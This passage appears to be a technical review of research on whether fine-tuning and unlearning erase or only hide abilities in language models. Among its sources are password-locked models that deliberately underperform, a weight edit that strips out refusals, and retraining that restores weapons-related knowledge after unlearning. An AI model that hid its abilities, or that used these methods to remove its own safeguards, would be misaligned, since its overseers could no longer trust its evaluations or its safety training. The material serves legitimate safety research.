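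Bruijns and colleagues then trained the successful networks to refuse one task. They replaced its answers with a refusal token and included the other task, with its normal answers, in 10% of the sequences. Networks from imbalanced pretraining learned to refuse the target task and rarely refused the other. Networks from balanced pretraining also refused many examples of the other task, especially early in fine-tuning. The result was similar whichever task was the target.

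To find out why, they examined the networks from before refusal training. They replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, which removes any information about the particular input.

| Pretraining | Copy-first accuracy without the second attention layer | Copy-last accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |

The balanced networks scored about as well as random guessing between the first and last symbols. They seem to have used the second attention layer to identify the task. The imbalanced networks kept copying the last symbol, even when the examples called for the first. They had been trained mostly on that task at the start, and it seems to have become a default that the second attention layer could override.

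Activation patching gave similar results. Bruijns and colleagues changed the answers in the four examples to indicate the wrong task, then restored one part of the network's activity from the original run. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy returned.

| Pretraining | Activity restored in the second layer | Copy-first | Copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Attention keys | 99.8% | 99.3% |
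| Balanced | Feed-forward input | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Imbalanced | Attention keys | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Imbalanced | Feed-forward input | 54.9% | 89.3% |

The balanced networks used the same pathway for both tasks. The imbalanced networks relied mostly on attention for copy-first and on the feed-forward layer for copy-last. In these networks, the two pathways still overlapped, and the results varied widely between networks. Restoring the attention keys and values together fully recovered either task, even though copy-last barely depended on the second attention layer.

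### Why shared circuits spread refusal

In networks trained to refuse one of two tasks, Bruijns and colleagues copied activity from a sequence of the refused task into a matching sequence of the other task to see which parts triggered a refusal. In balanced networks, the attention keys triggered refusal but the feed-forward layer did not. In imbalanced networks, the attention keys and values and the feed-forward layer all contributed. Refusal had reused the components that mattered for the original tasks.

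This differs from a wrapper that leaves the old circuit alone and changes only its output. But any network that refuses just one task must first identify the task, so these components would matter even if training had added the refusal later in the computation. Restoring the pretrained weights one component at a time would show more directly where the change is.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared circuit makes selective refusal difficult. Suppose the refusal score is w · h, where h is the network's internal state and w is a set of weights. Training on a state hᵣ from the refused task adds a multiple of hᵣ to w. If η is the size of this step, the refusal score for a state hₖ from the other task changes by

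η (hᵣ · hₖ)

If both states have length 1, hᵣ · hₖ is their cosine similarity. Raising the refusal score by 10 on the target task raises it on the other task by 9.5 if the similarity is 0.95, but by only 0.5 if the similarity is 0.05. Bruijns and colleagues found that the similarity began close to 1 in balanced networks and close to 0 in imbalanced ones. The formula has the same form as the interference between similar facts that Kaplan and colleagues described.

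The calculation also suggests why the unwanted refusals came early. Examples of the kept task produce almost no correction until the network starts refusing them. Training then has to separate the two states, and their similarity did fall during fine-tuning in the balanced networks. Accuracy on the kept task dropped and later recovered.

Whether the circuits are separate seems to matter more than the exact pretraining schedule. Some balanced networks developed separate circuits under other training settings, and those networks also refused more selectively. Fixed mixtures of 85% and 15% also reduced unwanted refusals, although Bruijns and colleagues trained only five networks on each. Across all settings, the correlation between specialisation and the highest rate of unwanted refusal was −0.70 in two-layer networks but only −0.21 in four-layer ones. The link may be even weaker in models with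 dozens of layers.

### Rules in an artificial language

In the copying tasks, fine-tuning taught the network to refuse. Bruijns and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether pretraining order matters when fine-tuning strengthens a rule instead. They generated short personal profiles that followed or broke rules such as "if the name is Alice, the job is builder". They pretrained one group of four-layer transformers on data with a constant 40% rate of rule-breaking sentences. For another group, the rate rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total exposure to rule-breaking sentences. They then fine-tuned both groups on sentences that broke no rules.

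When the networks generated text freely, both groups had almost stopped breaking the rules. But when a prompt triggered a specific rule and called for the word it governed, the networks trained at the constant rate were more likely than the others to break it.

Both the number and the timing of the rule-breaking sentences mattered. Networks that saw many of them early and few later broke fewer rules at the end of pretraining than networks trained in the opposite order. After fine-tuning, the first group broke more rules than the second, about as many as networks that had seen 80% rule-breaking sentences throughout. Behaviour before fine-tuning was therefore a misleading guide to how well fine-tuning would work.

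In the networks that saw mostly rule-following sentences first, rule-following depended more on attention in the first layer. When the researchers blocked attention from the final word to the word that triggered the rule, these networks broke the rule more often than the others did, though their sentences stayed grammatical. This shows that they processed the rules in a more concentrated way, but not that rule-following and rule-breaking used separate circuits. Early practice may simply have made the rules stronger.

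Together, the two experiments suggest that the way pretraining organised two capabilities helps predict whether fine-tuning can suppress one without the other. Suppression should be more selective if the capabilities use separate circuits, and more likely to affect both if they share one.

### Entanglement in larger models

Large chat models also refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some middle layers separate harmful requests from the harmless ones a model wrongly refuses, but that the two become increasingly mixed in deeper layers. Later computation may therefore not preserve the information needed to tell them apart.

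*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction controls refusals of harmful requests across many kinds of input. The directions for mistaken refusals differ from task to task, and applying one correction to all of them disrupts the model's refusals of harmful requests. The mechanism that produces a refusal may therefore be simple, while the decision about when to refuse depends on how the model represents each task.

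Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions in the weights that were specific to safety. They also compared the updates from safety, harmful and mathematics training. Although safety and harmful training concern the same behaviour, the main directions of their updates were never the most similar of the three pairs and were sometimes the least similar.

None of these findings shows that pretraining order caused the entanglement. Developers rarely control when a large model learns each ability, and two abilities may share circuits because they require similar computations.

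### A test that could decide

Researchers could test whether a change in a large model is local or distributed by swapping parts of the weights between a base model and a fine-tuned version that has lost an ability. Putting base weights into the tuned model tests whether reversing the change in that part restores the ability, and putting tuned weights into the base model tests whether the change in that part is enough to remove it. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) uses a similar design for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and compares the results with those for random parts of the same size.

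The choice of parts should distinguish a change in few places from a simple change that runs through the whole network.

| Part of the update reversed | One local component | One simple shift in every layer | Many unrelated small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in a few layers or heads | Most of the ability returns | Little returns | Little returns |
| The strongest direction in every matrix | Most returns if the component's change is simple | Most returns | Little returns |
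| A random part of equal size | Little returns | Little returns | Recovery grows with the size of the part |

Researchers should choose the parts on one set of prompts, test them on another, and reverse them both individually and in groups. The choice of controls also matters. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, some of the first random sets of layers in Tulu shifted the behaviour as much as the six middle layers did, because they happened to include an important later head. After the researchers excluded the layers already known to matter, none of 20 new random sets in either model shifted it by more than 30%.

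Researchers could use the same models to test the link with pretraining. They could measure how much pairs of abilities share circuits in the base model, predict which pairs fine-tuning will fail to separate, and then train the model to suppress one ability from each pair. OLMo would be a good candidate because its developers publish pretraining checkpoints, which researchers could use to check whether abilities learned at different times are easier to suppress separately.

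## What recovery by further training proves

When a fine-tuned network regains a lost ability after brief retraining, researchers often conclude that the ability was never gone. Psychologists have long reasoned this way about animals. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes cases in which a learned response disappeared and then returned with less training than one would expect if the animal had lost the memory.

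Fast recovery is stronger evidence that an ability survived fine-tuning if a network that had lost it completely would relearn it slowly. Suppose survival and complete loss are equally likely beforehand, and 90% of networks that kept the ability regain it within ten updates. If 30% of networks that lost it also regain it that quickly, fast recovery raises the probability of survival only to 75%. If just 1% do, the probability rises to 99%.

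Recovery by further training doesn't prove that an ability survived fine-tuning, for three main reasons. The network may learn the ability from the retraining data, related skills may make it easy to learn, and the network may produce the old behaviour through a new mechanism.

### Retraining that teaches

Feng, Xu and colleagues showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that a relearning test can create the improvement it is supposed to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions from the same set. Phi-1.5 came out before these authors were invented, so it had no knowledge of them to recover. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to accidental regularities in the questions.

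A relearning test needs a control network that never had the ability, because only the difference between the two networks counts as evidence that the ability survived. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) also requires that the retraining data give no direct information about the test questions. This requirement helps, but it can't replace the control network, because Phi-1.5 improved on questions left out of its training.

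Another approach is to measure how much a model has to absorb. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up the model's extra loss during training:

Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. With losses in bits, the sum estimates how much useful information the model learned from the data. Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. A model that stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops at once has learned about 19 bits, while one that improves steadily over 1,000 examples has learned about 950.

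Bringing out an existing ability should take much less information than teaching a new one. But needing little information doesn't prove the ability was already there, because a single example can sometimes reveal a whole rule. Learning the expected answer format can also lower the loss early in training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can pass on behaviours the model would not have produced on its own.

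### Controls with a matched history

Related knowledge can also speed relearning, so Zhou gave the control the same exposure to names, answers and question formats. The experiment used 576 invented facts and several copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One copy learned, for example, that Myrorak's element is zoridium. The control learned Myrorak's registry code and that zoridium is the element of something else. Another copy learned the wrong element for Myrorak. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 unrelated facts before training on the facts the first copy had learned.

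Early in retraining, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 0.177 more in the copy that had once learned the fact than in the control, so its odds grew by an extra factor of about 1.2. The copy taught a wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so practice with the question alone does not seem to explain the result. However, the wrong answer may have slowed that copy down. Having once learned the fact saved about 0.7 of an update, or 18% of the roughly four updates the model needed to learn an entirely new fact.

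When relearning began, however, the copy that had learned the fact still gave the right answer log-odds about 0.4 higher than the control did. Its advantage in relearning remained after statistical adjustment for this difference. A harsher procedure nearly removed the initial difference, but only by reducing both copies to guessing.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came closer to equal starting points. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs almost agreed. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network that had copied the same outputs learned Korean at about the same speed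 as the English-only model. The advantage therefore came from what the bilingual model's weights had kept, not from its outputs or from the copying.

A control can also vary from one training run to the next. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that rebuilding a never-exposed reference model changed the results for individual facts by as much as 0.93 natural-log units at the 90th percentile. That is about five times the average effect Zhou measured in a different model, so comparing one fact in two networks would show very little. Researchers need to average over many facts and several copies of the control.

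### When the hidden capability is known to exist

Researchers normally don't know whether an ability survived fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty by fine-tuning language models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. With the password, they could confirm that the capability was present and measure how well an unlocked model should perform. They then tried to restore that performance without the password.

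On programming and mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One worked solution can't teach a model to solve hundreds of different programming problems, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

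The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their unlocked performance. On a task that involved explaining errors in code, training on reference explanations left them far below that level, while training on the unlocked model's own explanations brought them close to it. A test that relies on poor or unfamiliar demonstrations can therefore underestimate what a model has kept.

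Recovery also carried over to other domains. Training on one area of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, restored performance on the rest. When the researchers locked a model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations in one improved performance on the other. On multiple-choice questions, recovery usually spread between subjects but varied more. Recovery spread to some extent even when each domain had its own password, though these locks were weaker to begin with. Demonstrations from a domain not used in the locking were not very effective.

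This breadth suggests the model had learned a general switch between strong and weak answers. The switch could be a component that blocks strong answers or a shift in the odds between the two kinds of answer. Greenblatt and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so their results fit both suppression and reweighting.

### Why reinforcement learning is less reliable

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without demonstrations, by rewarding correct answers. In one method, they had the model answer 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation when the initial weak answers were good enough. It worked less well in mathematics, where the weak model was very poor, and failed when the locked model produced random tokens.

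Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model actually produces. If a locked model solves one problem in 20, a round of 640 attempts contains about 32 correct answers. If it solves one in 1,000, more than half the rounds contain none. The capability can be intact in both cases, so failing to recover it through reinforcement learning is weak evidence that it is gone.

Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these results suggest. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to perform especially well with the password, which may have made the strong behaviour easier to recover. They also trained small transformers with a lock from the start instead of adding one through fine-tuning. These transformers needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, so how quickly an ability can be recovered depends partly on how the network learned to hide it.

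### A signal below the threshold

The toy network of Samanta and colleagues shows how one number can hide a working signal. Its output for a feature B is

max(0, s + b)

where s is a score that rises when B is present and b is a bias. Another feature, A, points in exactly the opposite direction in the compressed space. Suppose s is 0.5 when only B is present and −0.5 when only A is. If training lowers b to −2, the sums are −1.5 and −2.5, and the output is zero in both cases. Raising b to −0.1 gives 0.4 for B and still zero for A. Retraining that changed only this number could bring B back quickly, since the score never stopped distinguishing the two.

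Restoring the old bias let 100 such networks detect an average of 35.5% of the inputs containing B, with false alarms on about 1% of the others. Recovery was incomplete partly because the networks had never fully separated A and B. Adding equal amounts of both leaves the compressed state unchanged, so no output stage can detect the change. In a matched group of 30 networks, the detection score after restoring the bias was 0.820, a little below the 0.853 before suppression.

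Samanta and colleagues also found several cases where the same explanation fails:

- Taking the absolute value of the sum instead of restoring the bias makes B's output large again, but for the wrong inputs. In the example, B alone gives 1.5 and A alone gives 2.5.
- In a network with an extra trainable layer, the detection score was 0.787 before suppression and only 0.538 after the researchers restored the bias, because the layer had changed what reached the output.
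- With GELU, a smooth activation function that has no hard cutoff at zero, B's typical output fell from 0.136 to 0.007 but still distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it as well as before.

The absolute-value case shows that a recovery test needs inputs on which the ability should not appear. For example, a model retrained to write French hasn't regained its old ability if it now answers every question in French.

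The bias repair and the linear probe had failed in the networks whose encoder could also change. A more flexible predictor still scored 0.722 there, down from 0.931, but adding a little noise reduced this to 0.502. A failed repair or probe therefore doesn't prove that all the information is gone, though in this case the remaining trace was fragile.

### Recovery that retraces the erasing change

Further training may restore an ability without undoing the change that removed it. Two studies from 2026 compared the path of recovery with the path of loss and reached different conclusions.

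*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks whose knowledge could be read directly from the weights. Each network learned a logical formula such as "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)". Each group of variables, called a clause, appeared as a pattern of large weights in the first layer. The researchers erased a clause in one of three ways, then retrained the network for up to 60 passes through the data. The table shows the median number of passes before the network again recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfied the clause.

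| Method of erasure | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss on the clause | 7 | 37, but 54% of runs never recovered |
| Subtracting the weight change that strengthens the clause | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs never recovered |
| Training a new network to imitate the old one without the clause | 17 | No run recovered |

The new network is close to a control that never knew the clause. It still learned the clause in 17 passes over direct examples, so retraining on such examples distinguishes the methods only modestly. Retraining on the other clauses distinguishes them much better, because those data contain no examples of the erased clause. Palit and colleagues cite similar results from the 1980s and 1990s, in which training networks on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones.

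To trace the recovery, Kodama and colleagues compared two sets of weight changes for each neuron and clause. Let e be the change needed to return from the erased weights to the original ones, and r the change that retraining actually made. They split r into a part along e and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

(length of the part along e) / (length of r)

For networks erased by subtraction and retrained on unrelated clauses, the average was between 0.96 and 1.00, far above the roughly 0.3 to 0.4 expected from a random change in vectors of only four to eight numbers. Retraining therefore moved the weights almost entirely along the line of the original change. The measure doesn't capture how much of that change the network undid, or whether the weights moved back or further away, although the return of the clause suggests they moved back.

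### Recovery around an intact edit

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found a direction d in each model's internal activity that was associated with refusing harmful requests, and edited the weights so that layers wrote less of it or none at all. The full version of the edit is

W′ = W − ddᵀW

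The edit lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on 262,144 general examples, about 0.1% of which they estimate were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%. The edit lost 69% of its effect on average, and all of it in one model. Reinforcement learning on different data, with a weaker incentive to refuse, removed only 2% of the effect.

To see whether fine-tuning had reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues calculated

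−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where E is the edit, U is the later change from fine-tuning, ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries and ‖E‖² is the sum of E's squared entries. The result is 1 if fine-tuning fully reverses the edit and 0 if it reverses none of it. It never exceeded 0.0079. Fine-tuning did change what the layers wrote along d, more than along random directions, but the new pattern had little in common with the one the edit had removed. In the models with the full edit, the average cosine similarity was 0.071.

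Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered through other pathways, but they did not trace any. They measured only the matrices that write the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, so changes elsewhere could have restored refusals. The training data also contained roughly 260 refusals, and the comparison did not include a model that had never learned to refuse, so some of the recovery may be new learning.

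### What could reconcile the two findings

The results disagree partly because the two measures define recovery differently. Suppose an erasing change has length 10 and retraining moves the weights back by 0.1 along the same line. Kodama and colleagues' measure gives a score of 1, because all the movement is along that line. Glass and colleagues' measure gives 0.01, because retraining has undone only 1% of the change. But the low cosine similarity in the chat models suggests that the direction of recovery differed too.

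The changes used to erase behaviour were also very different. Kodama and colleagues removed clauses by training, or by subtracting a change that training had produced. This barely changed the weights, so a small change back could be enough to restore the clause. The steering edit came from a formula and removed a pattern spread over thousands of weights in each matrix. If another change could produce refusals, fine-tuning could restore them without rebuilding that exact pattern. A chat model also has many more possible ways to produce a behaviour than a two-layer network does.

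Palit and colleagues' experiments show that a network can reverse one part of a change while another part grows. In their small transformer, the shared shift that hid the old facts shrank as those facts returned. But the changes specific to each fact kept growing, apart from a brief pause, and eventually became larger than the shared shift. Someone who measured only the overall distance from the original network could miss the reversal that brought the facts back.

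A direct test would apply both measures to the same model after a loss caused by training and after a loss caused by a steering edit. Researchers could also remove the direction d again once refusals had returned. If refusals then disappeared, the model would still depend on the old direction, even though fine-tuning had restored only a small part of it. If refusals continued, the model would be producing them through another mechanism. Glass and colleagues predict that refusals would continue, but did not test this.

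### What relearning speed can distinguish

If a network relearns an ability faster than a well-matched control learns it, the network has kept something specific to that ability, so fine-tuning did not erase the ability completely. But it may not have kept the whole ability. The bilingual model, for instance, might have relearned Korean faster because it still represented Korean characters and common words, even if it had lost much of the grammar.

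Testing a model on material absent from the retraining data gives a better idea of how much information survived. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) separates whether particular information is still in the weights from how little training a model needs to become useful at a task again. If retraining on half of a set of invented biographies improves a model's answers about the other half far more than it improves the answers of a control model that had not learned any of the biographies before, the first model has probably kept much of that information. Quick improvement on the retrained facts alone would be much weaker evidence.

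Slow relearning does not prove that a capability was erased, as Luo and colleagues' grammar network showed. The speed of relearning also depends on the retraining data. Feng and colleagues found that models trained to forget something usually needed fewer examples to relearn it when those examples had the same format as the ones used for forgetting. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) accordingly interprets slower recovery as greater resistance to recovery, not as deletion.

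The speed of recovery is even less useful for distinguishing suppression from reweighting. Removing a block and reversing a reweighting can both take very few updates, and a network might also learn a way around a block that stays in place. Retraining a few weights at a time with the rest frozen could help locate the change, much like swapping parts of the weights between models. But the same retraining would have to fail on a network that never had the ability, since training even a few weights can add a new ability.

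## Whether unlearning removes knowledge from language models

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to erase particular knowledge, such as private data or information that could help someone build a weapon. Developers choose a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material the model should still handle well. Unlearning is the hardest test of the claim that fine-tuning only hides what a model knows, because it targets knowledge deliberately. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model worse at some tasks only as a side effect, so it is not very surprising when the underlying abilities survive.

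Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger define removal precisely in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a model that had learned the date and then fully unlearned it should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

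where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Researchers can't calculate this quantity for a large model, so they try to recover the knowledge instead.

### Common methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. On its own it soon ruins the model, so a variant called gradient difference also trains on the retain set. It minimises −L_forget + αL_retain, where α sets the weight of the retain loss.

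Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes a model's internal states at chosen layers towards a random direction when the model processes forget texts, and keeps them close to their original values when it processes retain texts.

A third method trains the model on false facts. Deeb and Roger rewrote each wrong option in multiple-choice questions as a plain statement, then trained the model on those statements.

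### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger applied all three methods to Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on 157 others. The facts came from historical dates, academic subjects and questions related to weapons. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

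After retraining both models in the same way, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by the original model's. This ratio was at least 88% for every method, in versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Guessing among four options inflates the ratio a little. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a ratio of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 70%, which is 83% of the way from guessing (25%) to the original score.

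The split matters because the facts are independent. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights. Retraining could also teach the question format, but the original model gets the same retraining, so this gives the unlearned model no advantage over it.

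Deeb and Roger used invented people with random birth years to check whether training on some facts could reteach the held-out ones. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after training on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They had no such control for the real-world facts, whose independence from one another depends on how well they chose the questions.

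Retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. This fits the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), which places most gradient-based methods at the lowest of three levels of forgetting, where a model stops producing the knowledge but may still store it.

### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

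The result was different for the birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first taught to the model by fine-tuning and then tried to remove. After RMU, retraining recovered most of the held-out birthdays, but after gradient difference or training on false answers, it recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. If the model originally scored 90%, its accuracy after retraining would be below 31.5%, about the same as that of a model that had never learned the birthdays.

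Retraining might have failed because the model had learned to hide each birthday separately. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them using only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. Retraining can therefore recover facts that a model hides selectively, which makes it more likely that the main experiment really erased the birthdays.

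An earlier version of the study reported that the model could recall the birthdays again, but its dataset accidentally gave some names more than one birthday. After a reviewer's question, Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, and the result changed.

They suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that further training can easily undo. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) also found a difference between knowledge from pretraining and knowledge from fine-tuning. Their probe recognised text that Pythia-70M, a small language model, had memorised in pretraining, but it did no better than chance at nearly every layer on a sentence added by fine-tuning. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts that researchers have just taught the model, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

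### What a probe should find after real erasure

Tests of a model's output can't show whether unlearning has removed knowledge from the model. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves this by taking any model that passes an output test and adding the original model's hidden features to one of its layers, connected to the output by weights of zero. The outputs stay the same, but a probe can read everything it could read in the original.

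However, a successful probe does not prove that unlearning failed. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed one class of images from a classifier and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer. They compared the classifier with one trained from the start without that class. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class.

| Network | CIFAR-10: output | CIFAR-10: probe | CIFAR-100: output | CIFAR-100: probe |
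|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% | 74% | 75% |
| Trained without the class | 0% | 77% | 0% | 85% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0% | 92% | 0% | 79% |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent and retain data | 0% | 67% | 0% | 67% |

The probe can recognise a class the network never saw because features learned from other classes also help identify it. Training on random labels, the image equivalent of training on false facts, seems to have left extra information behind on CIFAR-10, where the probe scored 15 points higher than on the retrained network. On CIFAR-100, the probe scored 79%, which is lower than on the retrained network and therefore not evidence that the information was retained.

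Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend training several networks without the forgotten data and comparing the unlearned network's probe score at each layer with the range of scores from those networks. A score above the range suggests that the data left a trace, while a score below it suggests that unlearning removed more than retraining would have.

Probe accuracy far below chance is also evidence that a network retains information. Rupa and Andy trained a small network to stop a probe from separating memorised from ordinary text, and the probe's accuracy fell to 19% in the last layer. Because the probe chooses between two answers, reversing them would make it 81% accurate, so the training had mostly flipped the signal instead of removing it.

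### Putting features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore forgotten knowledge without retraining. They started with an image classifier pretrained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tuned on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in the original network that were active mainly on birds. Removing these features from the original network cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 points and barely affected the other classes.

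They then showed each bird picture to both the original and the unlearned network and changed the unlearned network's features to

h_new = h_unlearned + 10(h_original − h_unlearned)

The knowledge counted as suppressed if the unlearned network called the picture a bird again. After unlearning with random labels, restoration at any of three layers raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100%. Most other methods also allowed a large recovery in at least one layer.

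The intervention may have supplied the answer itself. The restored values come from a network that has already recognised the bird, and the researchers chose the features because they indicate birds. Because of the factor of 10, a feature with a value of 2 in the original network and 0.5 in the unlearned one is set to 15.5, far higher than in either network. The test therefore shows whether later layers respond to a very strong bird signal, but not whether the unlearned network can still produce that signal from a picture.

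This problem is clear in one of the 12 methods, for which Jang and colleagues went back to the pretrained network and fine-tuned it only on the other nine classes. After restoration, this network labelled 95.7% to 99.6% of the birds correctly, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features that survive from pretraining. But while pretraining could have taught the network to recognise birds, it could not have taught it which of the ten CIFAR-10 outputs stands for them. Perhaps the amplified features were so unlike the nine familiar classes that those classes' outputs all scored below the unused one.

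Accuracy stayed at 0% even after restoration when some of the layers had been reset and retrained, which Jang and colleagues interpret as deletion. It could also mean that the retrained layers can't use the old features, even if earlier layers still compute them. A useful control would insert the same bird features while the network processes an image of a truck. If the network output "bird", the inserted features would be enough to produce that answer without any knowledge of what birds look like.

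*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) avoids much of this problem by copying activations in the opposite direction. It copies them from an unlearned language model, at the positions where the answer should appear, into the original model, which knows the fact. If those activations still carry the knowledge, the original model should continue to answer correctly. Otherwise, the right answer should become less likely.

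The original model can still get some help from the rest of the question, whose states remain unchanged. Lee, Kim and Jo account for this by also copying in the state of a model that never learned the fact. The degree of erasure at a layer is

(drop caused by the unlearned state) / (drop caused by the never-trained state)

with results limited to between 0 and 1. In one example, the unlearned state lowered the log-probability of the answer by 0.30 and the never-trained state lowered it by 1.30, so the score for that layer was 0.23. Layers that matter more for the fact count for more in the overall score. As a check, a model that had never seen half of the forget set scored between 0.46 and 0.50.

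They applied the test to Llama 3.2 1B, using facts about invented authors. A cutoff score of 0.77 best separated models that had learned the facts from models that had not. They used other measures to select the best version of each unlearning method, and these versions scored as follows.

| Method | Erasure score |
|---|---|
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
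| RMU | 0.67 |
| Training on plausible alternative answers | 0.82 |

The depth of erasure also varied by type of question. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", erasure was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but 0.03 for people's names. These results suggest that unlearning can change much more than a model's output. But the model had learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, so facts learned in pretraining might survive unlearning better.

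### A secret that returns in one step

Rupa and Andy also measured how quickly forgotten text returns. They trained a transformer with about 800,000 parameters to complete a secret sentence, then edited different parts of the model to stop it from doing so. When they trained the model on the secret again, the probability of the secret rose above 90% within one to three updates.

| Part edited | Updates until the secret returned |
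|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Attention values | 1 |
| Token embeddings | 2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 3 |
| Attention values and feed-forward layers | 3 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns after one update was never removed. But the direct test lacked a control network that had never learned the secret, and such a network may also memorise a single sentence in a few updates. The unedited network is a poor baseline because it could already recite the secret, so its two updates do not show how long learning takes.

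The secret did not return when they trained the edited network on ordinary text instead. Its probability stayed below 0.3% over 50 updates, and below 1.6% in a randomly initialised network. An edit can therefore survive unrelated training but be undone immediately by training on the secret.

Other unlearned models are less stable. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back forgotten content, and identifies syntax as the cause. The form of the fine-tuning text may therefore matter as well as its subject.

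### Models that never learned the material

The best comparison for an unlearned model is one that was never trained on the forbidden knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built several such models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering out documents related to biological threats before pretraining on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total.

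Models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove a subject resisted 10,000 training updates on 305 million tokens of text about that subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, at most a few hundred updates had consistently undone earlier safeguards added after pretraining. If those safeguards had erased the knowledge, the models that had them should have relearned it about as slowly as the filtered models.

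Unlearned models may retain less than the difference suggests. A broad filter also removes background knowledge that would help with relearning, so a model that had lost only the dangerous facts might relearn them faster than a filtered model.

Training on unrelated text gives a cleaner comparison. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text is at right angles to what it was before. When they fine-tuned the protected models on Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly failed. Models trained on filtered data gained no knowledge of biological threats from the same articles. The articles evidently did not teach the answers, so the protected models must have kept them.

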